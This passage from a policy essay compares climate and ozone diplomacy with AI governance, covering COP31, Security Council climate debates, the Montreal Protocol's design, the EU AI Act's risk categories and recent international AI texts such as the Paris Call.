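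They also failed to adopt a final pact. The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the text, which contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels (Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026)). The summits decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, and the EU and Saudi Arabia were far apart on coal, oil and gas, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung, writing for an NGO that supports developing countries, blame the EU for threatening to walk out. They say many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak terms on adaptation funding. Around 80 countries signed a separate target for using more electricity in place of fuels.

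### Climate change in the Security Council

Britain called the Security Council's first debate on climate change in April 2007, while it held the Council's presidency. Foreign Secretary Margaret Beckett argued that drought, floods and migration would cause conflict. China replied that the Council had neither the expertise nor the right membership to deal with the subject, and many developing countries agreed. They preferred the climate convention, where they all had a voice and rich countries had accepted special duties.

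Germany tried again in 2011. After Russia resisted, the American ambassador, Susan Rice, called the Council's inability to agree on even a simple statement "pathetic". The Council then adopted a statement that climate change might aggravate existing threats in the long run. In a 2017 resolution on the Lake Chad region, the Council asked for risk assessments and risk management strategies, which fits Odeyemi's finding. In 2020 the Trump administration's opposition stopped a broader German draft.

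The most ambitious attempt came in December 2021, when Ireland and Niger proposed a UN Security Council resolution to build climate-related security risks into the UN's work on preventing conflict. The draft would not have required anybody to cut emissions. It had 113 sponsors, and 12 of the Council's 15 members voted for it, but India voted against, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The Russian ambassador complained that the resolution would turn a scientific and economic issue into a political one.

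That complaint is close to Wæver's advice to keep the environment out of security politics. Russia, a major exporter of oil and gas, had an obvious interest in making it, and India and China worried that rich countries would escape their duty to pay. Governments can therefore call for calm, technical treatment of a danger because they don't want to act on it. The draft's sponsors wrote about "risks", but the word made little difference to opponents, who objected to holding the discussion in the Council because it can impose sanctions.

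There were also reasonable objections to the security approach. *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?* (2013) records the worry that it could justify larger military budgets without dealing with the causes of warming. It also cites the Marshall Institute's view that the security argument was "dangerously overstated", though the institute was an American think tank that opposed most climate regulation, so its judgment deserves somewhat less weight. The Security Council never ordered an emission cut. China, the United States and Russia, three of the world's largest emitters, all have vetoes and would be unlikely to let it try.

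### Declaring a climate emergency

In 2019 activists changed tactics and asked governments to declare an emergency. The British Parliament did so on May 1, Ireland's followed within days, and more than 2,000 national, regional and local bodies eventually did the same. If urgent language were enough to bring about sacrifices, some change should be visible after these votes.

Evidence that declaring a climate emergency leads governments to act is hard to find. Canada's House of Commons declared one on June 17, 2019, and the next day the government approved the expansion of an oil pipeline that it owned. New Zealand declared one in 2020, but Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) lists it with Canada and the United States among the countries rolling back climate action "at a staggering level". Britain wrote net-zero emissions by 2050 into law weeks after its declaration,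 but ministers had asked their advisers to study such a target the previous October. A 2021 study of declarations by British local councils, by Candice Howarth and colleagues, is subtitled "The gap between rhetoric and action".

In securitization theory, these declarations were securitizing moves without exceptional measures. Legislators described an emergency but carried on with ordinary politics. The declarations may have helped some councils hire staff and write plans, though nobody can say exactly what would have happened without them.

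The US government, by contrast, did use emergency powers over energy, but to support fossil fuels. Trump declared a "national energy emergency" on his first day back in office in 2025. That May, his energy secretary ordered a coal-fired power station in Michigan to stay open, days before its planned closure.

### Emissions and expected warming

The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, measured as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that, so they are now between half and two-thirds higher than in 1990. They were roughly flat in 2025, even though emissions from burning fossil fuels rose slightly, mainly because forests and land released less carbon than in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

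UNEP expects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 if governments continue their current policies and 2.6°C if they keep their pledges, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. Climate Action Tracker, a group of independent analysts, puts the figures at 2.7°C and 2.6°C. Countries' long-term promises, mostly to reach net zero around the middle of the century, would bring its estimate down to 2.1°C. The group says progress has essentially stalled for five years.

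The longer record is less bleak. In 2015, comparable projections of warming under the policies then in place were above 3°C, and UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) recorded a fall in the projection from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in one year. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and solar and wind power have grown faster than even optimistic forecasters expected. But to follow UNEP's new path, the world would have to cut emissions by an average of 5.7% a year until 2035. Fossil emissions fell by about that much in 2020, when governments closed much of the world economy because of Covid-19, but rebounded the following year.

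The Global Carbon Budget projects that fossil carbon dioxide emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because the conflict with Iran disrupted oil supplies. Emissions from oil are likely to fall by 1.9%. In 2022, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and fear for energy supplies similarly led European countries to use less gas and speed up renewable power, but Germany also brought coal plants back. Governments will spend a lot on energy security, which sometimes means using coal.

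### Who cut emissions, and what it cost

Over the past decade 63 countries reduced their emissions, by 1.8 billion tonnes in total, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Britain's emissions in 2024 were about half their 1990 level. Some of this reduction was easy, because electricity companies switched from coal to cheap North Sea gas in the 1990s, and some factories and their emissions moved abroad. A carbon tax on power stations caused much of the remaining reduction, and coal's share of British electricity fell from about 40% in 2012 to under 2% in 2020.

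Britain's main climate law fits Corry's description of riskification unusually well. In the Climate Change Act of 2008, Parliament set a target for 2050, required the government to adopt five-year limits on emissions, and created an independent committee to check progress. Only a handful of members voted against the Act, and it remained law throughout the Conservative governments of 2010 to 2024. It has far outlasted Biden's AI order, which was in force for 15 months, but the Conservative leader promised in 2025 to repeal it.

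Germany made the clearest sacrifice. From 2000 its electricity customers paid a surcharge to support wind and solar power. The surcharge peaked at about €24 billion a year in 2017, and households and small businesses paid most of it, because the government exempted many large factories that compete abroad. The Green Party was in government when the scheme began and wanted to replace nuclear power as well as coal, so fear of another Chernobyl was part of the reason for it. German demand helped manufacturers, increasingly Chinese ones, make solar panels cheap worldwide. Elsewhere the cost of cutting emissions has been modest. Britain's climate committee estimated in 2025 that reaching net zero would cost about 0.2% of national income a year on average.

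Voters have still rejected much smaller costs when they noticed them, and not because they thought the warnings were too calm. In 2018 the French government canceled a fuel tax rise after weeks of "yellow vest" protests. Australia abolished its carbon price in 2014, two years after introducing it, and Canada ended its consumer carbon charge in 2025.

The United States has gone furthest in leaving the system. Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on January 27, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Trump also ordered the country's exit from the 1992 convention and the IPCC in a January 7 memorandum, the White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). No other country had ever announced that it would leave the convention. Officials said that many of the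 66 organizations on the memorandum's list promoted policies in conflict with American "sovereignty and economic strength", according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026).

In practice the American government had already stopped attending meetings, reporting its emissions and paying its share, about 22% of the convention's core budget. It had also threatened other countries with tariffs if they supported a plan to cut emissions from shipping. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, because of growing demand for electricity and a return to coal. The Global Carbon Budget projects that American carbon dioxide emissions will fall by 1.3% in 2026. UNEP's lead author, Anne Olhoff, thinks the change in American policy will probably add 0.1°C to warming by 2100.

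### Would stronger language have worked?

*Emergency measures?* (McDonald, 2024) compares climate change with terrorism in the United States, Britain and Australia after September 11, 2001. Officials described both dangers as uncertain and discussed them in terms of risk and precaution. Climate change clearly endangered more lives, yet governments responded to terrorism with wars, new police powers and enormous budgets. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, pointed out in 2007 that the Iraq war had already cost the United States more than it would probably have spent on meeting its Kyoto target. Because officials used risk language for both dangers, the weaker response to climate change is not enough to show that this language failed or that governments should have treated climate change as a threat.

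McDonald attributes the difference to several factors. Terrorism seemed more immediate, a government could act against it alone, and the costs and benefits of acting looked better. Leaders' beliefs mattered most, and also affected how they judged the other factors. The choice of language may therefore be a result of the decision not to act. In the early 2000s the Republican pollster Frank Luntz advised his party to say "climate change" instead of "global warming" because it suggested "a more controllable and less emotional challenge". A correlation between calm language and weak policy doesn't by itself show that the language weakened the policy, since politicians who wanted weak policy may have chosen calm language to suit it.

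Experiments can avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the words. Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath found in 2016 that presenting climate policy in terms of its benefits for jobs, health or communities did little to increase Americans' support for it. In a 2012 study by Teresa Myers and colleagues, a national security framing angered some Americans who doubted climate change. However, a paragraph in a survey is much weaker than the months of speeches and news coverage a government can generate. American politicians also tried the security argument in practice. Military officers told senators that warming endangered national security, but in 2010 the senators still dropped a bill to limit emissions.

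There is better evidence that cost held back climate action than that framing did. Between 2010 and 2019 the cost of solar power fell by about 85%, and countries with very different governments and ways of talking about climate change built a great deal of it. China, whose leaders rarely describe climate change as a matter of survival, accounts for half of the emissions that renewables and electric vehicles now avoid. If framing were the main obstacle, cheaper panels should have made much less difference.

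Free-riding, in which each country leaves emissions cuts to others, fits American complaints about China and India under Kyoto. In surveys in four Western countries, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found that support for a climate treaty fell as its cost to households rose, and grew as more countries took part. But Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in 2020 that governments do not act as if they were waiting for one another. Britain's 2008 climate law did not depend on action by other countries, and many countries kept cutting emissions after the United States left. In their view, the main conflict is within each country, between those who gain from climate policy and those who lose. The EU's border tax on imports such as steel and cement could help to test this. If free-riding is the main problem, the tax should lead other countries to raise their carbon prices, because it removes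 the advantage of polluting. The domestic explanation predicts a much smaller effect.

Industry opposition to climate policy is easy to document, but its effect is harder to measure. Exxon's own scientists predicted warming accurately from the late 1970s, as Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023, while the company spent years publicly casting doubt on such predictions. If such opposition is decisive, countries with little coal or oil should adopt stricter policies than producers whose leaders describe the danger in the same way. They broadly do, with exceptions such as Norway, which has taxed carbon since 1991 and still exports oil and gas. But strict policies also cost fossil fuel producers more, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of lobbying from that of expense.

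The long delay between action and results may matter as much as any of these. A government that cuts emissions now will see little effect on temperature for about twenty years. Air pollution from the same sources harms people immediately, and Beijing reduced its fine-particle pollution by about a third between 2013 and 2017, partly by closing coal boilers so quickly that some homes and schools in the surrounding region had no heating. Governments seem more willing to take disruptive measures when results come quickly. But the Chinese premier also declared a "war" on pollution in 2014, so security framing could also explain Beijing's action.

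AI restraint would meet most of the same obstacles, and AI developers have no cheap substitute like solar panels. But serious harm from AI could come within years, and far fewer companies would have to accept limits. Comparing climate change with damage to the ozone layer can help show how much of the climate record is due to cost and how much to framing. Ozone damage comes close to the ideal comparison, a global danger that the same governments discussed in similar terms at the same time but that was much cheaper to remove.

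## The ozone treaty: a phase-out without an enemy

The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, would slowly drift up to it and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Governments eventually stopped almost all production of CFCs, though they had earned companies billions of dollars. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same treaty during the Cold War, and China joined later. None of them had to describe another as an enemy.

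### From a research treaty to a ban

Americans reacted first. They soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most sprays that contained CFCs. Western European governments thought the science too speculative to justify the expense, and the British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

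In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. President Reagan told the Senate that members would mainly cooperate on research and exchange information, and could negotiate limits later (Reagan Library, 2024). Two months after the convention, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957.

Governments adopted the first limits in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. The Americans had proposed cutting CFCs by 95% and the Europeans wanted only a freeze, so they settled on a 50% cut by 1998. They also agreed to freeze halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries could increase their use for ten years before having to cut it. The Soviet Union won a clause that let it finish factories it had already planned.

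In London in 1990, members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. They could act quickly because a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list, and the decision binds every member without ratification.

Members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. If current policies continue, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

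### Experts, exemptions, trade bans and money

Members set their deadlines on the advice of a panel of specialists, many of whom work in the industries that use the chemicals. The economist Scott Barrett writes in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) that once the panel has identified a substitute, governments can ban the old chemical, and companies that expect such bans have a reason to look for more substitutes.

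The treaty's members can exempt a use that is essential for health, safety or the functioning of society and has no acceptable alternative. Asthma patients, for example, kept CFC inhalers for years after factories stopped putting CFCs in refrigerators. A government could therefore accept the ban without putting its patients at risk.

But exemptions also helped governments avoid an expensive ban. Rich countries had agreed to give up methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone, by 2005. American strawberry and tomato growers had no cheap substitute and feared Mexican competitors, and the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its earlier use in the first year. It kept requesting smaller ones for about a decade. The United States had accepted stricter limits on CFCs, which posed the same danger under the same treaty but cost less to give up.

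The trade rules were meant to discourage countries from staying outside the treaty. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They also planned to ban imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and considered banning goods made with them, but experts found this impracticable. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) points out that members never had to impose these bans. Outsiders believed the threat because carrying it out served members' own interest in stopping production from moving abroad.

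Trade bans alone might have looked like bullying. China and India stayed out at first, arguing that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of its CFCs. In 1990 rich members created the Multilateral Fund to pay poorer members' extra costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In Barrett's account, the fund ensured that poor countries lost nothing by joining, while the trade bans would have hurt them if they had stayed out.

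The fund still matters, but donors have become less generous. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The treaty's experts had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

### Why joining paid

When a treaty with trade bans has few members, a country outside it can easily ignore it, because most of that country's customers are outside too. Each new member shrinks the outsider's market, and at some point staying out costs more than giving up the chemical. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, call this at best a coordination game, where each country does best by doing what most others do. The treaty therefore needs enough members at the start. The first 46 countries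 to ratify the ozone treaty included the United States, France, Germany and Japan, and by 2009 every country had joined, according to Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

The first large producers needed another reason to join, since the treaty then had few members to shut them out. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), finds that reason in American estimates of costs and benefits. The table gives the EPA's figures, in 1985 dollars, as Sunstein cites them from Barrett.

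| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

If the United States had acted alone, it would only have delayed the damage, because other countries' emissions would have grown. Yet even a delay appeared to be worth about 65 times its cost. The United States therefore faced no prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating whatever the others do. Reagan's officials had been arguing about whether to go beyond a freeze, and a similar analysis by his Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument in favor of deep cuts.

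The estimates were generous. EPA officials estimated that the treaty would prevent more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and they used a low discount rate, which gives more weight to people not yet born. Figures based on a 1997 Canadian study put global benefits at about $1.1 trillion up to 2060 and costs at $235 billion, a ratio of less than five to one, compared with the EPA's ratio of about 170 to one for the United States. Sunstein's argument depends only on officials having believed their numbers, and the American numbers could have been wrong by a factor of 60 without changing the decision.

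### DuPont changes sides

DuPont, an American company, made nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious danger. But it also lobbied against regulation and stressed how uncertain the science was. In the early 1980s it stopped funding research on substitutes, because customers would not pay more for a new chemical while they could still buy the old one.

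By 1986, CFCs were no longer very profitable, because the end of CFC aerosols in the United States had left too many factories competing for the remaining customers. DuPont's scientists had calculated that continued growth in production would seriously damage the ozone layer, and the company expected strict American rules whatever other countries did. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA and obtained a settlement that required a decision on domestic production. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the Reagan administration knew that without a treaty only American companies would have to give up CFCs.

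DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and few companies could make them. It endorsed international limits in September 1986. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its executives said they had followed the science and had not discussed money that week. Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed DuPont officials, think the company made the commercial decision in 1986.

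The company's cost forecasts changed with its interests. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. The following year its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the phase-out, and President George H. W. Bush then moved the American deadline to the end of 1995.

The phase-out therefore required a small sacrifice. Chemical companies gave up a product with thin profits and gained a market for a more expensive substitute, although Congress taxed some of their gains and electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water. Households hardly noticed, because CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Taxpayers in rich countries had paid about $2.3 billion into the fund by 2007. Governments accepted these costs because they expected to save far more by preventing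 illness, and the holdouts accepted them because of the fund's money and the trade bans.

### How calm was the framing?

In the treaty's preamble (FCDO 1990), the negotiators wrote about "precautionary measures" and scientific cooperation. The language of the public debate was much more alarming. In spring 1986, NRDC's David Doniger warned of an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump". The word "hole" frightened people more than a report of declining ozone could have. People could also easily picture skin cancer, which they connected with sunbathing. European officials accused the Americans of "scare-mongering".

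Maxwell and Briscoe believe fear of the ozone hole drove the negotiations. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates had deliberately set the hole aside because scientists had not yet established its cause. Both accounts can be true if the hole kept politicians interested while their delegates argued from the older models. Alarm alone cannot explain Britain's position. British scientists discovered the hole and their government had the same science as the Americans, but with ICI's business to protect, it resisted deep cuts until 1987. It began to advocate a full phase-out around the time ICI saw that it could profit from substitutes.

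In Corry's terms, this was riskification of a danger that frightened voters. The danger came from each country's own refrigerators and spray cans, and governments dealt with it through ordinary environmental law, without anyone asking for emergency powers. The case supports the idea that publicizing a danger without naming an enemy can produce binding limits, at least when the limits are cheap.

A later agreement helps to separate the effect of framing from that of treaty design. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Governments listed HFCs under the Kyoto Protocol, with little effect. In 2016 they added them to the Montreal Protocol through the Kigali Amendment, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). President Trump, who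 had taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement, signed a law to join in the HFC cuts. Bartels's *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts* quotes a veteran of the negotiations as saying that industry groups had asked him to. HFCs were always a climate problem, so a change of framing cannot account for the result. The fund, the trade rules and the available substitutes probably explain it.

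### The illegal emissions from eastern China

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, had been rising since about 2012, although the treaty's members claimed to have ended nearly all production by 2010. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using it because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

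The Chinese government inspected foam companies, closed illegal workshops and prosecuted offenders. Emissions fell sharply after 2018, which put the ozone layer back on course to recover, according to Axios' *UN report* (2023). The treaty's members handled the emissions as a question of data and enforcement and imposed no sanctions, even though Washington and Beijing were in a trade war. China could easily afford to comply. The offenders were small companies breaking Chinese law, and the government had little reason to defend them.

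Scientists detected the emissions because two countries happened to have instruments downwind. Large parts of the world have none, and at the 2026 meeting in Kigali members could not agree on the terms for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, conclude that emissions of these chemicals are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

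### Which of these conditions frontier AI has

A handful of companies in two countries develop the most capable AI models, much as a few chemical companies dominated CFC production. Even fewer companies make advanced chips, so governments could in principle deny chips to countries that stay outside an agreement. But China cannot get the existing American chip controls lifted by accepting safety limits. To use chips the way the ozone negotiators used trade, the United States would have to offer them in return for verified restraint, and it has shown no sign of wanting to. Payments like those from the Multilateral Fund could bring in poorer countries but would hardly persuade the United States or China.

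The lack of a substitute for more capable AI models matters most. Customers wanted cold food and did not care which chemical cooled it, whereas customers for a more capable model want the capability itself. DuPont could also give up CFCs, which barely made money, more easily than AI developers could give up the product they most want to sell. Several AI developers have promised to pause if tests show serious danger. DuPont made a similar promise in 1975 but kept it only in 1988, once it had alternative products to sell.

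An AI company could still act as DuPont did, on a smaller scale. If it could make its models safe more cheaply than its rivals, strict rules would bring it customers, and it might join safety advocates in lobbying for those rules. Its rivals would say it was using safety to shut them out, as European producers suspected DuPont of doing.

American officials in 1987 also thought that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country followed. Today's officials think the opposite about slowing AI development, so an agreement to slow it would depend far more on trust and verification than the ozone treaty did. Some narrower AI dangers look more like the ozone problem. Screening DNA orders costs little, protects the country that does it even if others don't, and still lets honest laboratories get the DNA they ordered. If large buyers purchased only from suppliers that screen,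 as the American AI Action Plan proposes for federally funded laboratories, suppliers in other countries would have a commercial reason to screen too.

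## Risk categories in AI laws and international agreements

The ozone treaty's members got other countries to follow their rules partly by controlling access to their markets. The European Union does something similar with AI, since companies anywhere must follow its AI Act to sell AI systems in the EU. The Act, adopted in 2024, is organized around risk, with stricter duties for more dangerous uses. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, notes that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The Act is therefore the most important test so far of what the language of risk achieves in binding AI law.

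### How the EU sorts AI systems

The Act bans a few practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and most police use of live facial recognition in public places. The bans took effect in February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

The category below the bans is "high-risk", and a system can fall into it in two ways. The first, which European Parliament Research's *AI Act* calls the product safety route, covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as an elevator or a medical device, or is itself such a product, if the law already requires an outside inspection. The second is a list of sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, grading exams, deciding who gets a loan and helping the police assess evidence. The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, use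 suitable data, keep records and make sure people can supervise it. For most of the listed uses, the company checks its own compliance and attaches the CE mark, which is also used on ordinary products such as toys.

For other systems, companies have only a duty of openness. They must make sure chatbot users know they are talking to a machine, and they must mark AI-generated images. Companies have no special duties for most AI, such as the AI in spam filters and video games.

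The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but it sorts systems into categories by legal definition, without calculating a probability. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because legislators listed recruitment as a high-risk use, whether an employer uses it for ten applicants or a million. A listed system can be exempt if it does only a narrow task, such as sorting files, and does not profile people.

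### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, the Act's categories depended on what a system was for. A large language model can write poems, screen job applicants or explain chemistry, so it fits no single category. After ChatGPT became popular, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of the level at which Biden's order required reports. The amount of computing is only a rough indicator of danger, so the developer may argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission may add smaller models that it considers dangerous.

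Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also restrict a model or remove it from the European market, which would cost a large developer much more than a fine.

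Independent experts filled in the details of these broad duties in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. A developer that signs the safety chapter must define levels of risk for each major danger and decide in advance which levels it will accept, leaving a safety margin for mistakes in its tests. If the remaining risk is too high, it must not proceed as planned and may have to withhold the model or take it off the market. These requirements are much closer to Corry's idea of precaution than anything in the list of high-risk uses. But the developer sets the acceptable level itself, as companies do under the ISO/IEC 42001 management standard.

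OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, complaining that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that refuse must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. The Code has "limited legal effect", according to the preamble to a 2026 amendment (Council of the EU, 2026), so signing gives limited protection. Only official European standards can create a legal presumption that a company complies, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

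### What legislators postponed and what they banned

In June 2026, legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They said technical standards and national authorities were late, so companies would face much higher costs than expected. European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and did not publish the first of the promised standards until October 2026.

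Other changes reduced the duties themselves. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system counts as a safety component only if its supplier intends it to protect people or property, so AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient doesn't count. Legislators also moved machinery to its own sector's rules and weakened a duty to train staff who work with AI. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new dates can stay there without meeting the requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Suppliers can also sell new units of it, which gives them a reason to release systems before those dates.

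In its press release *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament described the changes as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions and its "risk-based approach". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and dismisses the changes as "more cosmetic than real". Both treat the matter as a trade-off between protection and competitiveness, which is normal politics. The delay is defensible because companies cannot easily prove that they meet standards that have not been written yet. But the high-risk requirements were hardly a safety margin in Corry's sense, since legislators relaxed them before they took effect.

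From December 2, 2026, the same law also bans selling AI systems in the EU that are meant to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers general image generators too if such images are a foreseeable result and the supplier has no adequate safeguards. It does not stop developers from building the underlying capability. Legislators added the ban within months of an outcry over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which users had asked to undress women in photographs. They could point to identifiable victims, most of them women and girls, without having to estimate a probability, and industry could not plausibly argue that the product was worth the harm.

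### What other governments have agreed

Governments have also written risk into several international texts, most of which bind nobody.

| Text | Who must follow it | Main absentees | Military and national-security uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | States that ratify it | China, Russia | Defense excluded, national security optional |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | Nobody, though companies can report on it | China, Russia | No specific rules |
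| China's AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025) | Nobody, but separate Chinese rules bind public AI services | Not applicable | No specific rules for the armed forces |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue (2025) | Nobody | The United States opposed the panel's appointment | Excluded |
| Paris Call (2026) | Nobody in law | United States, China, Google, Meta | No specific rules |

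The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 members, separate from the EU. Its convention is the only treaty in the table. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign, in September 2024, but a state is bound only after it ratifies. Parties to the convention must assess what AI systems could do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with them. These duties apply fully to public authorities, but each state may choose how to deal with private companies, a freedom the American negotiators wanted. A state could therefore satisfy the convention without imposing new rules on a frontier developer. No court enforces the convention, and parties report to each other, as countries do on nuclear safety.

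The G7 countries took a lighter approach in the Hiroshima process, which Japan started in 2023. They asked developers of advanced AI to follow 11 recommendations, such as testing models before release and sharing information about incidents. Since 2025, companies have been able to publish their answers to a questionnaire from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. About 20 companies took part in the first round. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the process, though they may lose some goodwill.

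China's framework comes from its cybersecurity standards committee. It separates dangers in the technology itself from dangers in its use, and the second version grades risk by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh present it as a response to dangers including loss of control. Companies don't have to follow it. The 2023 rules on generative AI are binding, but they cover only services offered to the public, and officials use them largely to control what chatbots say.

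The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and global dialogue in August 2025 and limited both to non-military AI. The panel's 40 experts summarize evidence, somewhat as the IPCC does for the climate, but are not allowed to tell governments what to do. Every government can take part in the dialogue, including those outside the G7. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American officials complained that the UN was exceeding its authority. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want a global framework centered on the UN, and the Chinese government has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

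President Emmanuel Macron announced the newest text, the Paris Call, on November 9, 2026. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. That could matter because the AI Act's duties depend largely on placing a model on the European market, and it is unclear how far they cover models that a company uses only in-house. The signatories also promised to publish non-sensitive evaluation results and share alerts about serious incidents. They agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

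The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. An earlier list had six governments, and the Call remains open to others, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). Bessent took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak, and that it sets no shared risk limits.

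The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized, which requires little where no such standards exist. Macron introduced the Call by warning of "real risks to our collective security", but the text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), is mostly about evaluation and risk management. It also cites a UN Security Council meeting on AI in September as groundwork. A government can evidently use security language to bring companies to a meeting and risk language to write down what they agreed.

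### Are these risks in Corry's sense?

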